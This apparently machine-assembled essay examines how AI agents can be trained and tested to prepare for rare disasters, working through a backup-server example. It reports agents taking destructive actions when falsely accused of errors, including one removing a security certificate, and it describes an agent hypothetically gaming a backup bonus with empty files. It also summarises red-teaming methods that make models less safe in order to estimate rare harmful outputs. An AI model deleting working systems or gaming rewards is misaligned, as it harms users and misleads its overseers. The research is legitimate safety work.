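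Cash reserves work in a similar way. The professionals who ran the simulated lender in EnterpriseArena didn't need to know which month would be bad. But each kind of reserve helps with only some problems. Cash won't restore a deleted database, and a backup on the same premises may burn with the original. There is also no formula for how large a reserve against unimagined events should be.

Keeping options open requires even less foresight. An agent that moves a service to a new server can leave the old one running for a while, without predicting what might go wrong with the new one. This works well when the delay has few drawbacks and the agent would notice a problem before the old server is gone, but it doesn't help with a fault that appears a year later.

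Reserves and options do not change the agent's beliefs about the world. Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position*, a position paper on AI safety, that these beliefs should keep improving and that safety should be "antifragile", meaning that a system gets better through exposure to shocks. They measure the gap between the return of the best possible policy and that of the policy that looks best under current beliefs. A system is antifragile if this gap, averaged over successive belief updates, shrinks over time, and fragile if it grows. They recommend repeated stress tests, outside testers, benchmarks that change, and fallback modes for unexpected events.

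Their claim that catastrophic failures are inevitable is stronger than what they prove. Drawing on the black swan hypothesis, they show that in any world with at least three states and two steps, somebody could hold mistaken beliefs that lead to a disastrous policy. They don't show that every developer holds such beliefs.

The advice to keep testing doesn't depend on that claim, but the measure is hard to apply to an unseen disaster. The service without a backup has a true gap of 4 units per episode. Nobody can calculate that gap without knowing about the disaster, so Jin and Lee also allow a comparison with the best model the community can build. If that model also leaves out server failures, the measured gap is zero.

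To learn from shocks, a system must also survive them. An unprotected service has its first failure after 1,000 episodes on average and loses 5,000 units, and the running example has no smaller failures to learn from. Jin and Lee accept that perfect avoidance is unrealistic, and they say that designing methods to reliably shrink the gap is an open problem. They would stage the shocks in simulations or small-scale trials, where the system can recover. Switching off a test server on purpose loses far less than 5,000 units, and it adds to the data the kind of failure missing from 500 quiet episodes.

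## Training agents to prepare

A designer can choose how often a simulated server fails. At the true rate of one episode in 1,000, most training batches contain no disaster, so the agent learns to skip the backup. At a rate of one in ten, a batch with 50 episodes that lack a backup almost always contains at least one disaster. But the agent then prepares as if disasters were 100 times as common as they really are. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each disaster less weight in training.

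### Raising the disaster rate

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, describe the world as a mixture of normal operation and rare events. At each step, a rare event happens with a small probability ε, which can differ between states but doesn't depend on what the agent does. The probability of each possible next state is then

ε × g + (1 − ε) × f,

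where g is that state's probability in a rare event and f is its probability in normal operation, which also depends on the agent's action. The simulator replaces ε with a higher rate ε̂ and leaves f and g alone. To keep the averages correct, the learner multiplies whatever follows a rare event by ε/ε̂ and everything else by (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂).

If the designer raises the disaster rate in the running example to 0.1, a disaster has a weight of 0.01 and an ordinary episode has a weight of 1.11. Without the backup, a disaster counts as −49.9 and an ordinary episode as 11.1. The average is 0.1 × (−49.9) + 0.9 × 11.1 = 5, which is the true value.

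| Disaster rate in the simulator | Weight of a disaster | Weight of an ordinary episode | Standard deviation of weighted returns without the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (true rate) | 1 | 1 | 158 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 18 |
| 1/3 | 0.003 | 1.5 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 | 10 | 32 |

The average is 5 in every row, but the learner estimates it accurately much sooner in the middle two. After 1,000 unprotected episodes, the standard error is 5 at the true rate and about 0.6 at a rate of 0.1, which is small enough to detect a difference of 4. The error is slightly smaller at a rate of one third. At 0.9, the estimate is noisier again because ordinary episodes are scarce.

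Individual updates also improve. In a batch of 20 episodes with half of them protected, about 65 batches in 100 now contain an unprotected disaster, compared with one in 100 at the true disaster rate. If each group of ten has one disaster, the weighted average is 5 for the unprotected episodes and 9 for the protected ones. The learner no longer depends on one very large update that a cap might shrink.

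Frank and colleagues' algorithm finds a good rate as it goes. It evaluates a fixed policy by estimating the value of each state, meaning the discounted return from that state onward. The disaster rate starts at one half everywhere, and the learner repeats five steps:

1. Draw whether a rare event happens, using the current rate, then draw the next state and observe the reward.
2. Add the reward to the discounted value of the next state, and multiply the sum by the weight.
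3. Move the current state's value a little toward the result, and pass part of the correction back to states visited recently.
4. After a rare event, update T, a running average of what rare events contribute to the state's value. Otherwise, update U, the same average for normal operation.
5. Set the new disaster rate to |T|/(|T| + |U|), but keep it between a small minimum δ and 1 − δ.

For the service without a backup, T approaches 0.001 × (−4,990), or about −5, and U approaches 0.999 × 10, or about 10. The rate therefore settles at about one third.

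With the backup, every episode returns 9, so disasters contribute only a thousandth of the value and the best rate falls back to 0.001. A learner that keeps a separate rate for each state still meets many disasters whenever it goes unprotected. But for large problems, Frank and colleagues use one rate for all states. As an agent learned to prepare, that rate would drift down toward the true one or the minimum δ, and the agent would see fewer of the disasters it learns from. A fairly high minimum would guard against the agent forgetting what it had learned.

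### From measuring the danger to learning a precaution

Frank and colleagues tested the algorithm on a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. A fixed policy used just enough links to connect the cities, so any broken link cut some of them off. Undelivered traffic carried a heavy penalty. Each link failed about once in 1,460 days, but the algorithm eventually raised the simulated rate to about once in 54 days. Its estimate of the policy's value converged quickly, while an ordinary learner's estimate swung widely and reached the same value only in longer runs.

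The experiment shows that oversampling makes it faster to measure the danger of an unprepared network, which matters because each episode simulates ten years of traffic, day by day. But measuring the danger is only the first half of learning to prepare, and the experiment did not test the second half, because the policy never changed and the agent could not add a spare link.

In Frank's (2009) master's thesis, also titled *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, the agent built the network itself, adding or upgrading at most one link a day, so it could have learned to pay for spare links. Frank reports that oversampling did not outperform the standard method on this task. One possible reason is that the failures weren't rare enough. At one failure per link every 1,460 days, a nine-link network has more than 20 failures in a ten-year episode, even without oversampling.

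Both studies also assume that the designer knows which event to oversample. *OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) learns this during training. It uses a simulator with settings, such as wind strength, that vary by chance in the real world. The program alternates between two updates. The first improves the policy, weighting each episode by its real-world probability divided by its probability in the simulator. The second changes how often the simulator draws each setting, to reduce the noise in the first update. Rare events with huge penalties cause much of that noise, so the program tends to increase how often it draws the settings that produce them.

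One test used a modified version of Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape shifted and penalties were 1,000 times larger. The program learned to draw this rare landscape about 80% of the time when the agent could tell which landscape it was in. When the agent could not tell, the program drew the rare one about 90% of the time, close to the 91% that Frank and colleagues' rule would give if the two landscapes were otherwise equally hard. In a more complicated version, the rare event happened only when two settings coincided, and the program learned to raise the probability of both.

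An ordinary learner barely improved its overall score when it could see the landscape, because it learned to handle only the common landscape. Ciosek and Whiteson's agent also learned to keep a robot arm away from a wall that was usually distant but occasionally close, which the ordinary learner did not learn to do.

Of these tests, the Mountain Car version with a hidden landscape is the closest to preparedness, because the agent needs one way of driving that works in both landscapes. But the agent soon did as well as the ordinary learner even in common episodes, so it did not have to sacrifice much of its score for safety. Keeping a backup, by contrast, lowers the score in every ordinary episode. OFFER also cannot find an event that its simulator never produces, and if it starts by simulating disasters at their true rate, it has to wait for the first one like any other learner.

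Siew and colleagues provide the clearest example of a learned precaution. They adapted Frank and colleagues' method to an agent whose policy changes as it learns, and that agent could place a backup of a user's service on any of several servers. In a version with nine servers, an unprotected failure carried a penalty of 15,000. The agent's learned values for three choices in one state were:

| Choice | Learned value |
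|---|---|
| Backup on a different server from the service | −15.1 |
| No backup | −75.2 |
| Backup on the same server as the service | −81.2 |

The last choice is useless because the operator pays for storage and then loses the backup along with the service. The agent learned from simulated failures that this was worse than having no backup.

The ranking is right, but the learned gap of 60 units is puzzlingly small. A 1% chance of losing 15,000 should make going unprotected about 150 units worse, minus the cost of storage. The estimates may not have fully settled. Still, in another test with nine servers, the trained agent had higher costs than the comparison agents when nothing failed and much lower costs when something did. Preparedness requires this tradeoff, although failures in that test were ten times as common as in the running example.

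### What happens without the weights

If a designer raised the disaster rate to 0.1 but left out the weights, the agent would value the unprotected service at −490 and give up too much for protection, just like an agent that maximizes CVaR at 1%. It would make the backup against any loss above 10 units, although the backup is only worth making against losses above 1,000.

This mistake is easy to miss because, if the loss is 5,000 and the backup uses 1 unit, the agent makes the right choice with or without the weights. Only a test with a smaller loss or a precaution that uses more units would reveal the mistake.

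The weights depend on the designer's estimate of the true disaster rate, and an estimate that is too low can cancel the benefit of simulating disasters. If the designer estimates the rate at 0.0001, ten times too low, the weighted average without the backup is 9.5, and the agent skips the backup even if it has met thousands of disasters in training. Any estimate above the break-even rate of 0.0002 would avoid this.

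Frank and colleagues' method also needs a simulator with a control for that disaster. OFFER can be used without knowing in advance which settings are dangerous, but it requires the real probability of each setting. Both methods depend on a simulator that models the precaution accurately. For example, if every simulated backup restores perfectly, the agent gains nothing from learning to test one.

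### Training against an adversary

A designer who has no estimate of the failure rate can use a second program to look for dangers. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (Kedia, Dan and Choudhury, 2023) applies this approach to robots that move among people. A robot usually plans around a forecast of where people will most likely go. If the cyclists in the data nearly always stay in their lane, the forecast will be that the next one does too, and a self-driving car may pass too close. If the car instead plans for the worst thing a cyclist could do, it might never pass.

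Kedia and colleagues trained a forecaster and a planner against each other. The forecaster looks for movements that make the planned path do badly compared with the path a demonstrator took in the same situation. The planner tries to close that gap. In symbols, they play for

max over forecasts, min over plans, of E[c(planned path, forecast) − c(demonstrated path, forecast)],

where c is a cost that rises as the robot gets too close to a person. A further term keeps the forecasts close to the movements in the data.

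Subtracting the demonstrator's loss limits which hazards the forecaster will predict, because its score doesn't improve when a hazard would have hurt the demonstrator just as much. In the backup example, if the agent learns from engineers who always made backups, the forecaster might raise its score by predicting a disk failure that harms only the agent. The agent could then learn to make backups even if the data contains no failures. If the engineers never made backups, the same failure would hurt them equally, and the agent would learn nothing from it. Like the pessimistic agent with a mentor, this agent learns the precautions its teachers took but not the ones they neglected.

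The forecaster must also be able to predict events that are missing from its data. The constraint that Kedia and colleagues state rules out such events because of the form of KL divergence it uses. The loss they train on is more permissive, since it only penalizes the forecaster for giving low probability to movements that people actually made. The designer sets the size of that penalty, which controls how much the forecaster can exaggerate.

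The tests used a simulator, in which a robot moves among five people who ignore it, and recordings of real pedestrians. In both, the planner trained against the adversary had lower collision costs than an ordinary planner when people moved as they did in the data. In the simulator, it also collided less often when people moved as either forecaster predicted. Its paths differed from the demonstrated ones slightly more than the ordinary planner's did, about 5% more in the simulator and 1% more on the pedestrian data.

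Giving a cyclist more room before any sign of trouble is a precaution. But results on the pedestrian recordings varied more, and Kedia and colleagues leave for future work tests in which people suddenly change direction.

An adversary can also search for an agent's own rare mistakes. As a language model improves in reinforcement learning, it gives fewer bad answers, so training has fewer chances to make them rarer still. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to produce those answers on purpose. This sampler tries to draw each answer with a probability proportional to

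p(answer) × exp(−β × reward),

where p is the main model's own probability of giving the answer and β sets how strongly the sampler prefers low rewards. It therefore looks for bad answers that the main model might still give, and it adapts as that model changes. The main model trains on its own answers as usual, with an extra term that makes the sampled bad answers less likely.

In a small test, a model added at most two tokens (words or parts of words) to the phrase "This man is a", so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of an offensive completion. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first but not much further. Their method kept reducing it to a far lower level, with almost the same average reward.

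They also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 varied prompts. The method gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of very bad answers, although the smaller model benefited only where bad answers were already uncommon. Running the sampler takes about as much computation as running the main model, so they gave the main model half as many updates to make the comparison fair. The method had an advantage only when ordinary training had nearly leveled off. When the main model still had a lot to learn, the comparison methods, which had twice as many updates, did much better.

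Zhao and colleagues warn that the sampler may have little to learn from if a model already rarely gives bad answers. That could be a serious limit for leading models, whose remaining failures are rare. The sampler is also a model trained to behave badly, so it could do harm if leaked. Unlike Frank and colleagues' weights, Zhao and colleagues' extra term does not preserve the average objective, and the designer has to choose how strongly to apply it.

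A sampler of this kind might find the one agent run in a million where the model deletes a database. It would not find a disk failure, because it searches only through the model's words. A reply that leaves out the backup also earns a good score unless the disk fails.

### Putting shocks into language-model training

None of these experiments trained a language-model agent on tasks where something outside its control occasionally breaks. Siew and colleagues' agents chose among server locations using tables, simple functions or small neural networks, and Zhao and colleagues' models wrote single replies. In principle, the same approach would work for a language-model agent. The designer would add server failures to practice tasks, make them more common than in reality and weight the results to correct for the difference.

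One obstacle is GRPO, the common training algorithm that divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. Suppose each group has 20 attempts, half of them protected by a backup, and the disaster rate is 0.1. About 35% of groups contain no unprotected disaster, and each of those pushes the agent away from the backup with a strength of 2. The other 65% push toward it with an average strength of only about 0.6, because a disaster increases the standard deviation as well as the difference between protected and unprotected scores. On average, groups push against the backup with a strength of about 0.3. Weighting the episodes after the division makes this worse. A designer would need a variant of GRPO without the division, or a considerably higher disaster rate.

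The practice tasks must also not signal when a shock is likely. If failures happen only in tasks with unusual instructions, an agent can learn to make backups only when it sees those instructions. Adding failures at random to otherwise ordinary tasks removes that clue. It is hard to predict whether an agent that learned to make backups would also keep a cash reserve, since the two precautions have little in common except that both guard against rare shocks.

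### Paying for precautions

A designer can also reward the precaution directly, with a bonus of 5 units for a working backup, the average loss it prevents. An ordinary episode then scores 14 with the backup and 10 without it. This has the same effect as subtracting 5 units from the short-term score of each unprotected episode. If the loss is only 500, the bonus is 0.5, and the agent correctly declines to give up 1 unit to earn it. A fixed bonus for anything that looks careful would be the same whatever the size of the loss.

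Badly designed bonuses encourage hoarding. If the agent earns 5 units for every backup it makes, each copy after the first brings another 4 units after expenses but adds almost no protection. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only one backup per episode, but cash reserves have no such obvious limit. In EnterpriseArena, money from selling shares raised the final score dollar for dollar, so an agent could gain by building a reserve far larger than any danger justified.

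An agent may also learn to save an empty file, which would score 15, compared with 14 for a real backup, because it earns the same bonus without the one-unit loss. Random checks can fix this. If the designer tries to restore one backup in 20, a penalty of more than 20 units for an empty one makes a real backup score better on average. An agent can learn from these checks far more easily than from disasters because they happen more often. If it saves 59 empty files, it has a 95% chance of being checked at least once. Siew and colleagues' agent didn't need such checks because the simulated failures already gave useless backups a low score.

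A bonus for taking precautions works when the designer knows what a good precaution looks like and can verify it. Simulated disasters let the agent work out which precautions help, but only if the simulator is realistic.

### Checklists and gates

Developers can also change an agent's behavior without training it, by giving it written rules or using software to block certain commands. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on agents falsely accused of an error. In each of 365 tasks, the work is correct when the accusation arrives, but the agent cannot access the facts that would disprove the accusation. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

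Many agents broke something that worked. Across 14 recent models, the share of runs in which the agent caused damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognized that it had no replacement and that the removal would disable secure connections to the website.

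Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. The first was a written rule requiring the agent to have new evidence it can check before deleting or reversing verified work. The second was a gate in the surrounding software that held back commands to delete or reverse such work until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed again. The third applied the gate only when the recent transcript showed signs that the agent was accepting a false accusation or ignoring evidence.

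| Safeguard | Runs with damage | Average harm (0–100) | Acceptance of false blame (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 34.4 | 37.6 |
| Written rule | 13.2% | 11.4 | 16.3 |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 11.9% | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Gate triggered by warning signs | 10.8% | 8.9 | 17.1 |

The written rule alone produced most of the improvement. Written advice doesn't always work this well. In CivBench, agents checked on their rivals less often than their playbook advised. The rule in this study was stricter and applied to specific actions, which may have made it easier to follow. More agents accepted the blame with the plain gate, but it prevented slightly more of the damage because it acts on the command regardless of what the agent believes.

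All the accusations were false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have caused no damage. Mao and colleagues leave justified accusations to future work, so their results don't show how often the safeguards would block a necessary repair. The accusations also came up in every run, and the safeguards were instructions to hold back from an action, not to prepare for an event.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the drawbacks of gates. Its gate uses a handwritten description of how to undo each action in a customer-service system. Before the agent changes anything, the gate looks for a sequence of steps to reverse the change. It scores the sequence by its weakest step and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8 or no sequence exists.

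The tests covered six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and task type. Average task scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18. Five did worse on retail tasks, where GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. In retail, the gate most often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want even though the store can't easily reverse them.

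Even the airline gains may come simply from blocking changes. With Qwen3-8B, a version of the gate that blocked nearly every change gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the two explanations, and that task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented.

In the running example, a gate that prevented every disaster but wrongly refused more than one job in ten would earn less than the agent that always makes a backup. A gate would usually do better to require a precaution and then let the job continue. For instance, an agent about to delete a database could first have to show a backup that restores correctly. Making the backup uses 1 unit, while refusing the job gives up 10.

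A safeguard triggered only by irreversible actions doesn't protect against a disk that fails by itself, because the agent does nothing irreversible beforehand. To cover that case, the software would have to check for a backup before every job. This would protect the service even if the agent never learned why backups matter, but only while the check stayed in place.

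## Testing whether an agent is prepared

A tester who sees only an agent's results needs a very long test to rule out a rare disaster. If the agent fails with probability p in each episode, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean episodes, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes takes about 3,000 clean episodes, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about three million. If one failure occurs during the longer test, the tester needs about 4.7 million episodes in total.

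Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. By the rule of three, the company would have to drive 300 million clean miles to show that its car belongs on the road. They ran into the same problem in simulation. One of their agents had to keep a simulated human figure standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. For a 95% chance of seeing a single fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent had used in training. (Their appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p episodes at over 50%, but it is about 14%.)

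### Searching for failures

To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's risk of failure from the start of an episode. The finished agent failed too rarely to supply training data, so they trained the network on earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. For each test, their program drew 10,000 random starting poses and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the agent fell. The median search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. For agents driving in a racing simulator, where hitting a wall counted as failure, it took 5 episodes instead of 1,000.

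Finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are, so the program also estimates the failure rate. It draws each start in proportion to its natural probability times the square root of its predicted danger, then weights the results to correct for drawing dangerous starts more often. For the standing agent, this method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 without it. For the driver, it needed 750 instead of 11,000.

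The method also helps testers choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the standing agent, saved at different points in training. In plain testing, 36 of them never fell, so a tester would have had to pick one of the 36 at random. Using the guided test, the researchers picked a version that was more than three times as reliable.

This approach depends on weaker versions of the agent failing in ways related to how the final version fails, and on some starting conditions being more dangerous than others. In the running example, the disaster has a probability of 0.001 under every starting condition, so searching over them would not reduce the testing needed. If the tester can choose when the disaster occurs, no search is necessary.

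In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) test an agent that balances a pendulum upright while random pushes disturb it. The agent fails about once in 51,000 episodes. The test program learns which pushes to apply at each step of an episode. It first treats the worst few episodes in each batch as failures, even if the pendulum only wobbled, and learns to produce more like them. It then raises the standard until only real falls count. Weights correct the final estimate, as they do in training.

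With 50,000 episodes, plain sampling produces about one fall, and its estimates were off by 103% on average. The learned program's estimates were off by 51% and were nearly always too low. The pendulum can fall left or right, and a single program tended to find falls on only one side, so its estimate was about half the true risk. With two programs, each could specialize in one side, and the average error dropped to 10%.

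Ten repeated runs of the single program agreed closely, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A tester who took that agreement as a sign of accuracy would have trusted a figure that was half the real one. Corso and colleagues found that their methods failed when the program had to control many disturbances at once, which is a serious limit for an agent with dozens of tools.

### Rare failures of language models

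A language model's failure can be rare either because only unusual inputs trigger it, or because the model picks its words partly by chance and so fails only occasionally on an ordinary input.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small models would output a particular token when given random text. The models always output their top-rated next token, so a rare output could come only from an unusual input. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion samples per model and type of text to establish the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. The most accurate methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then adjusted their estimates to account for the search.

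Another method, which did not need to find such an input, split the model's internal activity on each sample into two parts and recombined every first part with every second part, so n samples gave n² combinations. It was less accurate, partly because the two parts are not really independent. But Wu and Hilton point out that searching can be hopeless even where estimating is easy. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output of a secure hash function, yet the probability of that output is simple to calculate.

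When a search finds nothing, the estimate is zero. This is the error of the learner that drops the backup after 500 quiet episodes. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a way of scoring estimates that penalizes a zero heavily but not infinitely. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty is

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

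The small number ε keeps the penalty finite at zero, and α sets how much larger the penalty is for guessing too low than too high. With α = 2 and ε close to zero, an estimate ten times too low receives almost five times the penalty of one ten times too high. This suits the running example, where wrongly skipping the backup loses more than buying it needlessly.

Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that approaches the rare event in stages. If each stage keeps the most promising tenth of the samples and generates new ones from them, six stages reach an event with a probability of one in a million. The staged method often did better than the recombination method when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When it penalized underestimates much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate.

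Failures on ordinary inputs are closer to the case of an agent that suddenly deletes a database. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent the same 313 harmful requests to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. To estimate the probability of compliance more efficiently, they altered the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampled answers from this version, and weighted them by how likely the original model was to give them. The results matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

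Their method needs examples of the bad behavior to start with, but Yang and colleagues' method, iterative unalignment, does not. It trains a copy of the model to make the event more common, using a signal that is informative even when the event doesn't happen. For example, if the event is that a certain word appears, the signal is the probability the copy gives that word at each step. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and the program strengthens the penalty whenever the weights on the samples become too uneven. The tester then samples from the copy and applies the weights.

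For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in 100 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method used about 950 times less computing. For more common events, the training takes more computing than it saves. When the event was three words appearing in order, with a probability of about one in 390, the method took about 59 times as much computing as plain sampling. It began to use less only at probabilities of around one in 33,000, so a tester looking for a one-in-1,000 failure would do better with plain sampling.

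As with the pendulum, the estimate can go wrong if the copy never learns to produce one kind of failure. Suppose an agent can delete a database in two ways, each with a probability of one in 20 million. The copy does it the first way in half its runs and the second way in one run in 10,000. In nine out of ten batches of 1,000 samples, the second way never appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the tenth, a single sample with a very large weight makes the estimate more than five times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a tester who runs one batch will probably see similar weights and an estimate that is too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights in a batch don't prove that the copy covers every way the event can happen.

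They suggest that for an agent, the signal could be a step that the failure requires, such as issuing a delete command, even if most such commands would be refused. They tested small models on harmless events, mostly the appearance of particular words, because they could check the probabilities of those events.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure each test query's probability of producing a bad output, which is often tiny but not zero, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is e⁻⁸, or 0.03%, among 100 queries and e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, among 1,000. In their model, the exponent halves again with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is e⁻², or 14%, for 10,000 queries and e⁻¹, or 37%, for 100,000.

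When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the actual result 86% of the time. But they assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. A forecast based on ten-minute jobs would be little help in predicting what happens in week-long ones.

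### Measuring preparation instead of disasters

These methods look for things the agent seldom does. But an unprepared agent skips the backup in every episode, even though this rarely has consequences, so a tester can see the problem in the first episode.

Suppose an agent makes a backup in all of 300 test episodes. By the rule of three, we can be about 95% confident that it skips the backup less than 1% of the time. If a disaster strikes in one episode in 1,000, whether or not there is a backup, then the agent loses its data in less than one episode in 100,000. A tester who only counted losses would need 300,000 episodes without one to support the same claim.

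The tester still has to show that the backups work. If the tester wipes 300 copies of the service and restores every one, they can be 95% confident that restoration fails less than 1% of the time. Together, the two tests support a loss rate below one in 50,000, but with at least 90% confidence instead of 95%, because either result could be a fluke.

A tester can measure other precautions in similar ways, for example by recording the lowest level a cash reserve reached, which EnterpriseArena's balances show, or how often an agent checked for threats. In CivBench, agents checked every 30 to 75 turns instead of the recommended 20. A backup's age and location are also worth recording.

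Counting precautions can mislead a tester because an agent can take the right precaution for the wrong reason. The model that usually survived in EnterpriseArena raised money to grow rather than as a precaution. An agent might also make backups only because all its training examples began with one, and it would then make them even when they were unnecessary. A tester can find out the reason only by changing the circumstances and checking whether the agent's behavior changes.

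### A test with matched worlds

One way to test whether an agent is prepared is to give it the same job in several worlds that differ in a single number. No published benchmark seems to do this for rare disasters, but the running example is enough to sketch such a test.

| World | Disaster probability | Loss | Price of backup | Average without backup | Average with backup | Right choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
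| Standard | 0.001 | 5,000 | 1 | 5 | 9 | Buy |
| Small loss | 0.001 | 500 | 1 | 9.5 | 9 | Skip |
| Expensive backup | 0.001 | 5,000 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Skip |
| Frequent small loss | 0.01 | 500 | 1 | 5 | 9 | Buy |

An agent that considers only the size of the loss will wrongly buy the expensive backup, and one that considers only the price will wrongly buy the backup against the small loss. The standard world forms one pair with the small-loss world and another with the expensive-backup world, and the two worlds with a loss of 500 form a third pair. The worlds in each pair differ in one number, and that difference changes the right choice. If passing a pair requires choosing correctly in both worlds, as in AGENTABSTAIN, an agent that always buys will fail all three pairs, and so will one that never buys.

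The test needs no disasters if the tester scores each choice by its true average return, as a designer can when selecting agents. An agent that never buys the backup loses 4 units in each world where it is worth buying. An agent that always buys it loses half a unit in the small-loss world and 1 unit in the expensive one. Averaged over the four worlds, the first agent loses 2 units per episode and the second loses less than 0.4.

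A single average would therefore make the hoarder look nearly ideal. That may be fair when there is only one precaution, but a real agent could buy dozens, and the losses would add up. It is better to report neglect and hoarding separately. If the agent made no mistakes in a world, 60 runs there would be enough to support the claim that its error rate in that world is below 5%. Testing every world this way would take 240 runs.

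When an agent can choose how much of a precaution to take, the test needs to penalize excess. For example, a second backup on the same disk should lower the score by another unit, and holding cash should incur interest charges or delay a useful investment.

The worlds should also vary in how the agent learns about the danger. To test whether the agent can weigh a manual against a log with no failures, the tester could give it a manual that lists 10 failures in 10,000 runs. The log could cover 500 runs in some worlds and 100,000 in others. Only the longer log would justify dropping the backup in the standard world.

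Some types of disaster should appear only in the test. If a developer trains an agent on disk failures and power cuts, the tester might use a mistaken deletion or a supplier's bankruptcy. A backup protects against both deletion and disk failure, so the agent could pass the deletion test out of habit. The bankruptcy calls for a precaution the agent has never practiced, such as a second supplier. The documents the agent can read must mention the danger, or skipping the precaution would not be neglect.

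In a separate set of runs, the tester can trigger the disaster after the agent has had a chance to prepare. These runs test whether the precaution works and how well the agent recovers. They should not count toward the preparedness score, because an agent that never made a backup could still score well by repairing the damage skillfully.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show that a record of outcomes can differ greatly from a record of conduct. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June and found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways that same month.

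The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes this as part of a pattern of cars driving into work zones. It also mentions a widely shared video of one trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the cars behind them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the department restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* adds that the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

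Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so these incidents would not change its injury statistics. Both findings can be true because the 82% covers all of the cars' driving, which is mostly ordinary, while the department judged how they behaved in a particular situation, without waiting for somebody to be injured there. Injury crashes are common enough among human drivers to make the 82% comparison meaningful.

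The large total may also include little evidence about any one situation. If a kind of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the rule of three would put its rate below one in 90 million miles, but only for the same mix of roads. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the cars used freeways in only five of 13 operating areas. If, for example, 1% of the miles were on freeways, the upper limit on the rate would be one in 900,000 miles for freeway driving and much higher for freeway work zones.

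Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so three cars in one closure are not three separate pieces of evidence.

This is hard to call neglect, because work zones are not rare disasters and the news reports don't show whether the cars had any warning of the closure. But a preparedness test for such cars would look much like the department's approach. It would present closures with missing cones, confusing lane markings or officers directing traffic, and record whether the car slowed down or changed its route in time. A car that entered the closure would fail even if the road was empty.

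### Agents that have learned the test

The simplest way to test a new agent is to replay situations in which it failed before. Uesato and colleagues tried this, and for the typical standing agent they found a fall in about 10,000 episodes instead of 110,000. But one of their five agents handled every replayed start and still fell from others, so replays alone would have missed its failures.

Once developers train on a fixed set of test disasters, or a description of the test ends up in a model's training text, a pass shows only that the agent can handle those disasters. Testers can keep some types of disaster secret and replace them after use, but inventing new types is slow.

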